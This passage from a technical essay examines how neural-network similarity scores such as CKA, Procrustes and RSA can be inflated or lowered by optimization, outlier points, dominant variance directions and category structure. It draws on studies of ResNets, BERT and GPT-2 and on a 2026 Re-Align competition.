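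### Optimizing two scores at once

A natural precaution is to report a second score alongside the one that was optimized. Whether this helps depends on how freely the two can vary. Cloos and colleagues examined this by choosing a pair of values, $a$ for score A and $b$ for score B, and adjusting the artificial data to minimize

$$|s_A(X,Y)-a|+|s_B(X,Y)-b|.$$

They repeated this for a grid of value pairs and saved every combination the optimizer passed through. The outline of these combinations approximates the range possible for a given recording.

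For Siegel 2015, a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Similarly, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 implied an even higher unregularized regression score, but a regression score of 0.9 was compatible with a wide range of angular Procrustes scores. Cross-validated ridge regression scores could vary independently of angular Procrustes scores.

RSA and CKA were also mostly independent when the researchers compared Euclidean distance tables by cosine or correlation, even though both scores compare stimuli pair by pair. Centering the distance tables first made the two scores equivalent. This apparently minor choice therefore determines whether RSA can serve as a separate check on CKA. On this evidence, a high CKA score adds little information about a network trained to a high angular Procrustes score, but angular Procrustes is a real test of a network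 trained on CKA.

Yamins and Nayebi's guarantee of a good Procrustes fit is consistent with these results, because it only becomes useful when CKA is extremely close to 1. When the optimizer fails to reach a pair of values, the pair may be impossible or the optimizer may have got stuck, so the mapped ranges may leave out some achievable pairs.

### Free numbers and networks

A single matrix with a CKA near 1 and poor decoding shows that a high score isn't sufficient evidence of shared information, but it doesn't show how often a trained network would end up like that matrix. The optimizer can change each of the 128,436 numbers in the artificial version of Siegel 2015 independently. A network uses the same weights to respond to all stimuli, so training usually can't change its response to one picture without also changing its responses to similar pictures.

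The network is typically trained on a task as well. If it has to report either the color or the motion of the dots depending on a cue, it needs information about the cue, whatever the similarity loss rewards. But the task loss protects only the variables that the task requires. When researchers train an object classifier to resemble visual cortex, the task loss doesn't prevent the classifier from leaving out a cortical signal unrelated to the object's category.

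Cloos and colleagues also caution that their method mixes the behavior of the score with that of the optimizer. A different optimizer, or a starting point other than noise, might capture the components of the recording in a different order.

There is some evidence that high scores can mislead even when nobody optimizes them. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared three networks on CIFAR-10 images: one trained with the correct labels, one trained with random labels, which it could only memorize, and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was relatively high. Yet the filters in those layers looked drastically different, and linear classifiers fitted to the layers' responses showed that the features weren't equally useful for recognizing the objects.

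### A network stitched to itself

The experiments so far raise a score and check what else changes. One can also start from a trained network, keep its behavior fixed, and see how far the score can move.

Csiszárik and colleagues, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, did this by means of stitching, a technique that joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. If $R_1$ is the part of the first network before the cut, $T_2$ is the part of the second network after it, and $S$ is a simple map between them, the stitched network computes

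$$F(x)=T_2\big(S(R_1(x))\big).$$

Both networks stay frozen, and only $S$ is trained. In a convolutional network, $S$ mixes the layer's channels in the same way at every position in the image. If the stitched network performs well, the first network's representation contains the information that the second network's later layers need, and a linear map can put it in a form they can use. Stitching therefore tests for shared function, but the result depends on the chosen map and how well it is trained.

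Least squares finds $S$ by making the mapped activations as close as possible to those of the second network, ignoring how the later layers use them. Task training instead adjusts $S$ until the stitched network's outputs match the second network's outputs. When Csiszárik and colleagues stitched pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers with different starting weights, task training preserved nearly all of the accuracy at most layers, and the worst join, after the first convolution, kept 80% of the accuracy. Least squares did considerably worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers.

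They then started from the least-squares map in a smaller ten-layer network, trained it on the task, and tracked the scores. Performance rose as the representation became more useful to the second network, but both regression $R^2$ and CKA with that network's own representation fell. $R^2$ had to fall because the least-squares map has the highest $R^2$ by definition, but nothing in the definition of CKA forces it to fall.

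The earlier experiment, in which researchers rejoined a network to itself and lowered the CKA at the join by training, used a ResNet-20 with three times the usual number of channels. They added 0.1 times the CKA to the classification loss, and the CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7 within two passes through the training images. They report that the result held across a large range of training settings.

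Average CKA between separately trained ResNets was about 0.92 after stitching. A linear map that does no noticeable harm can therefore make a layer score as less similar to its original self than to the corresponding layer of a different network. The later layers were frozen and could not compensate, so the map must have changed mostly aspects of the representation that had little effect on their outputs.

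The published run lowered CKA only to somewhat below 0.7, even though the map was free to mix all the channels, whereas CKA approaches 0 in the constructed examples with many duplicated units. The run lasted only two passes and used a small penalty, so it does not show how low CKA could have gone.

### Choosing a network's CKA values in advance

Davari and colleagues changed the weights of the whole network to alter its CKA map, the table of CKA values between all pairs of its layers. Researchers often use such maps to draw conclusions about architectures, for example that very wide or deep networks have a large block of late layers with nearly identical representations.

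They started with a trained network and a map of their choice, $M^{\text{target}}$, and continued training on

$$L=L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\big(M_{ij}-M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\big).$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the current CKA between layers $i$ and $j$. The distillation loss $L_{\text{distill}}$ penalizes differences between the network's outputs and those of a frozen copy of the original. The function $\ln\cosh$ behaves like a squared error when its argument is small and like an absolute error when it is large.

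The weight $\lambda$ began at 500 and changed at every step. If accuracy on validation images had dropped by more than a set tolerance, the procedure multiplied $\lambda$ by 0.8, which favored the original outputs. Otherwise it divided $\lambda$ by 0.8, which favored the chosen map. Training therefore moved the CKA values as far toward the map as the tolerance allowed. A higher tolerance gave a closer match to the map and lower accuracy.

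In the main experiments, Davari and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 further passes through the training data. They tried to raise CKA between the first and last layers, to raise it between all layers, and to lower it between all layers. They repeated this with a vision transformer of eight blocks, and with CKA based on a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the inner product with a similarity that decreases as the distance between two responses grows. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

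| | Original | First and last layers raised | All raised | All lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional network, RBF CKA | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Most of the manipulations reduced accuracy by half a percentage point or less. Lowering CKA everywhere reduced the vision transformer's accuracy by 3.5 points, and with a narrower RBF kernel the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 81.7%. At least with this procedure, there are limits to how far the scores can be changed without a large loss of accuracy, and the limits seem to be tighter for lowering the scores than for raising them.

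To show how arbitrary a map could be, Davari and colleagues also used pictures as targets, with the CKA value for each pair of layers serving as a pixel. The resulting maps closely resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, and the networks that produced them had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

Davari and colleagues used training to remove the block of similar late layers seen in wide networks. They took ResNet-34 networks with two, four and five times the usual width and trained them to match the similarity map of the network of ordinary width. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The block may still be a typical result of ordinary training, but wide networks can evidently perform well without it.

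The altered CKA maps still resembled the target when the researchers computed them on scans of lymph node tissue, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 training images. This makes the manipulation harder to detect, because testing on new stimuli, a sensible check in general, would not have exposed it here.

Two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so equal accuracy is limited evidence of equal function. The distillation loss makes such differences less likely by keeping the manipulated network's outputs close to the original's. Davari and colleagues also tested the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C, a set of pictures corrupted by blur, fog, noise and similar damage. Average accuracy was 66.0% for the original and between 65.5% and 66.0% for the three manipulated versions. None of them had been trained on corrupted pictures. I think this is good evidence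 that the changes in CKA made little difference to how the network generalized, though the test didn't compare the networks' answers on each picture.

To see how the network had done it, they plotted the last hidden layer's responses along their two largest principal components, using the version with CKA raised between all layers. The responses to a group of pictures from a single class had moved far from all the others. The loss did not require this solution. The next section explains why moving so few points is enough.

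These CKA values compare layers of the same network, so the experiments do not test similarity to a brain or a teacher. But they show that gradient descent on real weights can raise or lower CKA a lot, even when the network must also keep performing its task. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on all work that uses CKA, because some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. Their warning applies most to networks whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained networks that people download. A network trained with a similarity loss is a clear case of the same problem, because its training deliberately optimizes the score.

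### Raising the score with units that do nothing

In the stitching and CKA map experiments, the network's function stayed approximately the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies a broad class of weight changes that leave the function of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer exactly the same for every input. However complicated the change, it affects the hidden responses only by adding, duplicating or rescaling a unit's responses, or by the inverses of these operations.

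As described earlier, duplicating or rescaling units can lower CKA without changing the network's output. Adding units is more troubling for a similarity loss because it is an easy way to raise the score. In the simplest case, the new unit's outgoing weights are all zero, so it has no effect on the output but still counts towards the representation like any other unit.

Suppose a layer has the Gram matrix $K_Y$ and the target has the Gram matrix $K_X$. Add to the layer a full copy of the target's units, with responses multiplied by $c$ and with outgoing weights of zero. The layer's new Gram matrix is $K_Y+c^2K_X$. In the worst case the original layer has nothing in common with the target, so the inner product of $K_Y$ and $K_X$ is zero. If the two matrices also have the same norm, then

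$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{c^2}{\sqrt{1+c^4}}.$$

CKA is 0 without the added units, 0.71 at $c=1$, 0.97 at $c=2$ and 0.99 at $c=3$. It approaches 1 as $c$ grows, while the network's answers stay the same.

Theiss and colleagues demonstrate the effect with networks trained on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting weights found six solutions with two ReLU units each. These fall into two families, which agree on the task but compute different functions on other inputs. The similarity tables of solutions from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues took a solution from one family, added a unit with no outgoing weight, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. This moved the network's similarity table towards that of the opposite family without changing the function the network computes.

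This failure differs from the one Cloos and colleagues found. Their artificial data scored high but lacked some of the target's information. A layer with a full copy of the target's units has all of that information, and a fitted classifier could read it out, but the network doesn't use it. Training for similarity in the hope of making the network more robust would therefore produce an excellent score without changing its robustness, which is a clear case of causal Goodhart.

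The route requires spare units in the layer, and the layers before it must be able to compute the target's features from the input. Both requirements are easy to meet when the target is itself a small network. When the target is a brain area, a network can add only the part of the target that it can predict, so a large rise in the score would still mean that the network had learned something about the brain.

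Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pushes in the opposite direction during ordinary training. A unit with no outgoing weight adds to the penalty through its incoming weights but doesn't affect the output. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which, among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest weights all share one geometry, in which each feature's weight reflects its contribution to the output.

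Braun and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for two-layer linear networks. Without a constraint on the size of the weights, the hidden layer's responses could take almost any form. For a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, they chose weights that solved the task and arranged the hidden responses to the items in the shape of an elephant. When they required the smallest possible weights, the training data alone determined the table of similarities between items.

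Weight decay may not remove the added units when the loss includes a similarity term. The units still increase the decay penalty, but they also raise the score, so whether they survive depends on how $\lambda$ compares with the strength of the decay. Davari and colleagues trained their original convolutional network with weight decay at an ordinary strength and kept similar settings for the manipulated versions, and the network could still be trained to produce a similarity map shaped like a Christmas tree.

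## Why a few dominant directions or points set the score

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which responses vary most, and a few distant points can create such a direction. This is why Davari and colleagues could raise CKA between all the layers of a network by moving only the responses to one group of pictures.

### How each score weights the components

Any centered representation is a sum of principal components. Let $u_i$ be the pattern of the target's $i$-th component across the stimuli, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be its eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance it carries. With $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the model's components, CKA becomes

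$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,w_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Suppose the model is an exact copy of the target, except that random noise of the same variance replaces component $k$. With many stimuli, a random pattern is nearly orthogonal to any fixed one, so component $k$ adds almost nothing to the numerator. Cloos and colleagues derive the resulting scores:

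$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

The difference comes from how the two matrix norms combine the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which are the eigenvalues of the intact components. CKA's Frobenius norm squares them before adding, while the nuclear norm in NBS adds them unsquared. When Cloos and colleagues replaced single components in their five monkey recordings with noise, the scores closely followed these quadratic and linear relationships.

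Angular Procrustes applies an arccosine to NBS. The arccosine is very steep near 1, where $\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$ is approximately $\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{NBS})}$. Replacing a component that carries 1% of the variance therefore lowers NBS by 0.01 but lowers the angular Procrustes score by about 0.09.

For example, a target could have eigenvalues 10, 2, 1 and 1, and a model could match only the largest components and have noise in place of the rest.

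| Components matched | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 10, 2 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| all four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one of the four components matched, a similarity loss based on CKA can improve by only another 0.06. Even a small drop in task performance could outweigh that improvement, and training would stop there.

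If the model lacks a component instead of having noise in its place, the scores fall less. Each score is then the square root of the share that remains, measured in squared eigenvalues for CKA and in eigenvalues for NBS. In the cat, dog and truck example, the animal–truck distinction had an eigenvalue of 6 and the missing cat–dog distinction had one of 2, so CKA was $\sqrt{36/40}\approx 0.95$ and NBS was $\sqrt{6/8}\approx 0.87$.

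### The order in which a gradient learns them

The weighting also affects how quickly gradient ascent builds up each component. The gradient of CKA's numerator with respect to $Y$ is $2XX^\top Y$, and its part along the pattern $u_i$ is

$$2\lambda_i\,u_i^\top Y.$$

So a component grows at a rate proportional both to its variance in the target and to how much of it the model already has. In the example, the first component initially grows ten times as fast as the smallest two, and the gap widens as that component grows.

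For NBS, the gradient of the numerator is $XQ$, where $Q$ is the orthogonal matrix that best fits the target to the model. Its part along $u_i$ has length $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ however much of that component the model already has, so the gradient along the first component stays only about 3.2 times as large as along the smallest two. The denominators of both scores initially slow the growth of all components of a random starting matrix about equally, so they don't change the order in which the model learns them.

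Angular Procrustes is a function of NBS, so its gradient points in the same direction but has a different length. The same small gain in NBS raises the angular Procrustes score about six times as much at an NBS of 0.99 as at 0.5. This matters when a network is also trained on a task, because the angular score keeps pushing the network to match small components when the fit is already good.

The noise-to-data optimizations of Cloos and colleagues followed this pattern. They used a target with two components and gradually shrank the second. When the components had equal variance, optimizing any of the scores captured both similarly. As the second component shrank, CKA and regression captured it only when the score was near its maximum, while angular Procrustes captured it at a much lower score. Part of this gap comes from how the scores are scaled, since a model with only the first component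 of the example above scores 0.94 on CKA and 0.51 on angular Procrustes.

Cloos and colleagues then replaced two of the recordings with random Gaussian data whose components had the same variances. The scores at which the optimizer captured the random components were good predictors of the scores at which it captured the real ones. So the order in which components are captured seems to depend mainly on how the variance is distributed among them, rather than on what they encode. Their optimizer, Adam, rescales every step, so the growth rates derived above explain the order but not the exact timing.

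### Deleting components from a language model

Giving small components a low weight would be harmless if they carried nothing useful. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether they do in BERT, a Transformer language model. They deleted principal components from the responses of its 768-unit last layer, starting with the smallest. At each stage, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge the sentiment of sentences.

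To decide when a score had changed by a meaningful amount, they measured that score's average distance between networks trained from different random weights. They counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance. Besides CKA and Procrustes, they tested projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's responses. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

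| Score | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

After a layer was reduced to about 23 of its 768 components, its CKA distance from the original was still no greater than a retrained network's would be, but the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

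Ding and colleagues turned this into a benchmark by measuring how well each score ranks representations by their loss of function. They took the most accurate representation in a set as the reference, then correlated the other representations' distances from it with their differences in accuracy. The deletion test used ten BERT models with 14 levels of deletion each, and they averaged the results over five layers. The table gives Spearman rank correlations for this and three other tests.

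| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletions and starting weights | sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| depth of layer and starting weights | sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| random seed in fine-tuning | sentences built to defeat a common shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

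The Procrustes column also applies to NBS and angular Procrustes, which give the same rankings. CKA came last when the differences lay in the small components, but it did slightly better than the other scores when the representations came from different layers. No score did well on the antonym test. The correlations were also close to zero (0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes) when the researchers compared 100 image classifiers by their accuracy on corrupted pictures. So replacing CKA with Procrustes solves the problem of deleted components but doesn't make the score a good predictor of robustness.

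### One stimulus among ten thousand

A large component can come from differences among all the stimuli or from a handful of stimuli with extreme responses. Davari and colleagues prove what happens to CKA in the second case. Take a centered representation, keep a fraction $\rho$ of the points where they are, and move all the others a distance $c$ in the same direction. The CKA between the original and the altered copy then approaches

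$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the average response of the points that stayed, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the original responses. $D$ is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance. It ranges from 1, when one direction carries all the variance, to the total number of directions, when they share it equally.

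When $c$ is very large, the altered copy's Gram matrix reflects almost only the split between points that moved and points that stayed, so CKA measures how prominent that split was in the original. The first factor is the ratio of points that stayed to points that moved. The second is small if the mean of the points that stayed was close to the overall mean, because the original then barely separated the two groups. The third corrects for how widely the original's variance was spread across directions. For a given total variance, a wider spread reduces the Gram matrix's Frobenius norm, which is in CKA's denominator.

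A single outlier is a special case because, after centering, moving one point away from 9,999 others gives the same result as moving the 9,999 away from the one. So $\rho=1/10{,}000$, and the first factor is $1/9{,}999$. If the outlier originally had a response of typical length, the second factor is 1. With a participation ratio of 25, the limit is $5/9{,}999$, or about 0.0005, so two representations that agree on all but one of 10,000 stimuli can have a CKA close to zero.

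But by the same algebra, the point must be about 45 times the typical response length away before CKA drops to 0.7, and about 140 times before it drops to 0.1. If a hundred otherwise unremarkable stimuli move together, 4.5 typical lengths are enough to lower CKA to 0.7. Moving a single point can also lower NBS, but it has to move about 100 typical lengths to bring NBS down to 0.7.

Davari and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, drawing 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moving one cube away from the other. Their formula gives a limiting CKA of about 0.11, and the measured CKA quickly fell below 0.2. They also took a trained network's last-hidden-layer representations of CIFAR-10 pictures and moved a whole class in a direction that didn't cross a linear classifier's boundaries. CKA fell almost to 0, but the classifier labeled over 90% of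 the pictures correctly both before and after the move.

Moving points can also raise CKA if the same points move in both representations, because the separation between those points and the rest then dominates both Gram matrices. Suppose two layers each represent the same 10,000 stimuli with a participation ratio of 25, and their Gram matrices have nothing in common, so their CKA is 0. Moving the same hundred stimuli about eight typical lengths away in both layers raises their CKA to 0.9. Moving one group of pictures could make all the layers of the manipulated network look alike in the same way.

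A network trained against a fixed target can't use this trick because it can't move the target's points. But if the target already has a few extreme points, the network can raise the score efficiently by reproducing them.

### Dominant pictures in large networks

In some trained networks, a few points do dominate. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied the block of similar layers in very wide or deep networks. In these layers, the first principal component carries most of the variance. As its share approaches 100%, CKA reduces to $\langle u_1,w_1\rangle^2$, so the score compares only the first principal component of each layer.

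They found that a small number of pictures, which they call dominant datapoints, produced this pattern. Most pictures had small values on the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the dominant pictures all had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same architecture but different starting weights, the dominant pictures had white backgrounds. Plain images filled with the right shade of blue activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the original pictures.

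Nguyen and colleagues then computed CKA without the most dominant 10% of the test pictures, and the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. The high CKA between layers in the block correctly reflected their shared strong response to certain backgrounds, but it depended little on how they represented the other pictures.

The strong response also wasn't necessary for good performance. The researchers trained networks with a penalty whenever a layer's first component carried more than 20% of the variance. This removed the block without reducing accuracy, which rose slightly on CIFAR-100. They warn that the penalty may have other effects, so the gain doesn't prove that the block was harmful. Their networks were also large for their small datasets, and smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 had no block.

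If the target of a CKA loss were a network with a block of highly similar layers, the loss would mostly reward a strong response to a feature such as a blue background. Retraining the target from different starting weights could change which background color the loss rewards. Recomputing CKA without the stimuli that produce the most extreme responses would show how much the score depends on them.

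### The case for weighting by variance

Weighting by variance also has a principled defence. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA measures how well two systems agree when simple readouts decode the same signals from both. A readout takes a weighted sum of the units to reproduce a signal $z$, which has one value per stimulus. If large weights are costly, as strong synapses might be in a brain, the best readout in their framework produces an output proportional to

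$$XX^\top z=\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_i\,(u_i^\top z).$$

In the readout, the part of the signal along component $i$ is multiplied by $\lambda_i$. Comparing two systems' readouts multiplies two such factors, which explains the squares in CKA. If we average the agreement between the readouts over random, uncorrelated signals and normalize it, we get exactly CKA.

Harvey and colleagues also show that penalizing the strength of the readout's output instead of its weights makes all components count equally. The average agreement then equals the mean squared correlation from CCA. Mixing the two penalties gives a continuous range of scores between CCA and CKA. The choice of score can therefore reflect an assumption about how easily the next stage can amplify a weak signal.

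Equal weighting also has a drawback, because small components are often noisy. When Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models that differed only in their starting weights, the PWCCA distance between their seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA separated the layers better. The researchers suggest that random starting weights add noise mainly to the unimportant components, and that CCA-based scores give those components too much weight. Brain recordings also contain measurement noise, which a network trained with equal weighting would be trained partly to reproduce.

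Evidence also suggests that broad distinctions account for much of a network's similarity to a brain. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort images into only a few broad groups. With as few as eight groups, the networks scored at least as high as networks trained on 1,000 classes in RSA with high-level visual cortex, in both humans and macaques. They also agreed better with human similarity judgments.

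Mehta and Bonner's result could mean that broad distinctions are most of what matters in these brain areas, or that RSA mostly measures broad distinctions. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) gives some support to the second reading. It found that RSA's power to detect a dimension drops sharply when the dimension has low variance. In the human similarity data it used, the high-variance dimensions were broad, such as "food-related" or "animal-related", while the low-variance ones included "fluffy/soft" and "orange". Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with ridge regression, which can reweight a network's features, so RSA's insensitivity to low-variance dimensions is unlikely to explain their whole result. But regression scores also weight the target's components by variance.

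### When variance is a poor guide

Trained networks don't always fit the defence's assumption that later stages mostly use what is easy to read out. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that used an easy feature (color) and a harder one (shape) in similar ways, but color accounted for about ten times as much of the variance. If each feature occupied one component, a model that matched the color but had noise in place of the shape would score 0.99 on CKA and 0.91 on NBS.

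The language model GPT-2 is a more extreme case. Quemy (2026) found in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of its small version. On a test passage, removing the variation along both did not make the model's predictions worse. Keeping only the 32 directions of highest variance, which hold 99% of the total, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word) from 29 to 269. Pushing the layer's state along the directions of highest variance changed the output only about a fifth as much as pushing it equally far in random directions.

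The variances Quemy reports imply bounds on CKA with GPT-2's final layer. A model with the two dominant directions and noise everywhere else would score at least 0.98. A copy of the layer with only those two directions removed would score at most about 0.12, even though it would predict the passage just as well. A CKA loss with this layer as its target would therefore mostly reward a model for matching two directions that aren't needed to predict the passage.

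Variance isn't this concentrated in every network. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, it was spread more widely, and the directions of highest variance were about as useful for prediction as directions chosen for their effect on the output. Even there, the models needed 70–90% of the layer's dimensions to predict nearly as well as they did with all of them. The middle layers of the Qwen models had the same concentrated variance as GPT-2's final layer. How well variance identifies the directions that matter for prediction can therefore differ between layers of a single network.

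When the target is a network, one can test whether CKA's weighting is reasonable by deleting the network's components and measuring how its outputs change. If performance falls roughly in line with the variance removed, the weighting is reasonable. If small components matter much more than their variance suggests, NBS or angular Procrustes is safer. Neither would be enough for GPT-2's final layer, because a model with only that layer's two dominant directions would still have an NBS of about 0.9.

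Researchers can rarely delete components from a brain, but they can check whether the small ones recur across repeated measurements or across people, as noise wouldn't. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that people share many dimensions of their visual responses that conventional RSA can't detect. Dismissing the small components in such data as noise would discard real structure. But if a recording has few repetitions and its small components can't be reproduced, weighting by variance is better, because fitting those components more closely would mostly mean fitting noise.

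## Category structure and other easy regularities in the stimuli

The stimuli partly determine which components of a representation are large. If half the pictures show dogs and half show trucks, any system that tells the two apart will probably have a large component for that difference. If all the pictures show dogs, that component disappears, and the system's largest component may reflect pose or background. Two systems can therefore have a high similarity score mainly because the stimuli differ in some obvious way that almost any competent system responds to.

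### Class means and within-class deviations

Suppose the stimuli fall into classes, such as kinds of object. Any representation can then be written as

$$X=M+W,$$

where each row of $M$ is the average response to that stimulus's class, and each row of $W$ is the stimulus's deviation from the average. The Gram matrix splits in the same way:

$$XX^\top=MM^\top+MW^\top+WM^\top+WW^\top.$$

The first term depends only on the classes of the two stimuli, so it forms a table of uniform blocks. The last term contains the finer comparisons, such as which of two dogs is more like a third. If all the stimuli belong to one class, every row of $M$ is the same, so centering the columns turns $M$ into zero and leaves only the deviations.

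For example, two models might respond to many pictures from two equally common classes. Each model has one axis that separates the classes, with variance 10, and ten directions of within-class variation, with variance 1 each. The models agree perfectly on the class axis, but their within-class directions are unrelated. Half of each model's variance is therefore unshared. The scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{10^2}{10^2+10\times 1^2}\approx 0.91,\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{10}{10+10\times 1}=0.5.$$

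CKA is so high because it squares the variances. If the same within-class variance were spread over a hundred directions instead of ten, CKA would rise to 0.99, while NBS would stay at 0.5. RSA is also high here, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.83 for normally distributed deviations and squared Euclidean distances.

If we leave both models unchanged but show them pictures from only one of the classes, CKA and NBS both fall to about 0, provided there are enough pictures to keep chance agreement small.

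Categories inflate CKA less when the differences between classes are spread evenly over many directions. In the example, CKA drops to 0.53 with ten classes whose averages spread the variance of 10 evenly over nine directions. The inflation is greatest when a few coarse distinctions, such as living things versus artefacts, account for much of the variance.

This matters for a similarity loss because the network may already learn the class axis from the labels. If the example's target were a brain area and its model an ordinary classifier, the classifier would have a CKA of 0.91 before any training on brain data, and that training could add at most 0.09. The 0.91 would reflect real agreement about classes, but a researcher who attributed it to the brain data would be wrong, because it came from training on the labels.

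### The Re-Align Challenge

A 2026 competition shows how far people can move CKA by choosing what to compare. Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the machine learning conference ICLR, set two tasks. Entrants in the Blue track chose 20 vision models from a fixed list to maximize their mean pairwise CKA on a hidden set of images. Entrants in the Red track chose 1,000 images to make the models' representations differ as much as possible, scored as 1 minus the mean CKA. The images had to come from the validation set of ImageNet or from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles. Entrants in both tracks optimized the score only by selection, without training or altering a network. Re-Align counted 7 submissions, with 81 attempts in the Blue track and 90 in the Red, and one team won both tracks.

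The team's Blue report, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, treats the 141 available models as points, uses CKA as the strength of the link between each pair, and searches for the 20 points with the strongest links among them. Roughly $10^{24}$ sets are possible, far too many to check, so the team built up sets greedily, improved them by swapping one model at a time, and used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. Because the official images were hidden, the team computed CKA on its own images at two resolutions.

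The search selected mainly small convolutional networks, many of them designed for phones. The team had expected vision transformers to win, based on earlier literature.

| Set of 20 models | First proxy | Second proxy | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional networks | 0.6750 | 0.6492 | 0.7587 |
| larger ResNet-type networks | 0.6973 | 0.6310 | 0.7363 |
| vision transformers only | 0.4933 | 0.3923 | not submitted |

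The winning entry scored 0.7587, and the baseline entry scored 0.5557. The first proxy ranked the two submitted sets in the wrong order. A team that relied only on that proxy would have submitted the ResNet-type set and finished outside the top ten, whose lowest score was 0.7497.

The vision transformers did far worse than the other sets, but only on this team's proxies. Another Blue entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, submitted a set of only vision transformers, which scored about 0.70 on the hidden images, below the winner but well above the baseline. This entry used 500 pictures each from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and Imagenette, which has ten easy ones.

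| Set of 20 models | Imagenette proxy | CIFAR-100 proxy | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| convolutional networks and transformers, optimized on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| attention-based networks, optimized on both proxies | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| vision transformers, picked by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| mostly convolutional networks, several with built-in blurring | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

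The set that did worst on the hidden images scored highest on Imagenette. The entrants suggest that convolutional networks and transformers agree about ten coarse classes but differ on finer distinctions, which fits the decomposition into $M$ and $W$. I think selection also played a part. The two sets optimized on Imagenette scored 0.28 and 0.26 lower on the hidden images than on Imagenette, while the hand-picked set scored only 0.06 lower, as regressional Goodhart predicts. Four submissions are too few to separate the two explanations.

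*Dogs aren’t Cars*, the winners' workshop paper on both entries, attributes the similarity among small networks to "capacity-forced convergence", in which a small network lacks the capacity to develop idiosyncratic representations and so relies on the category signal that any competent classifier produces. The competition did not test this interpretation. The models on the list differ in design and training as well as size, and the winning set includes VGG-11, which has over 130 million parameters. Kornblith and colleagues had found the opposite tendency within a single architecture, where wider networks were more similar to one another. A better test would vary only the size of a network, or recompute the winning set's CKA on pictures from one category. If the networks share only category structure, that CKA should be low.

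### Winning with pictures of dogs

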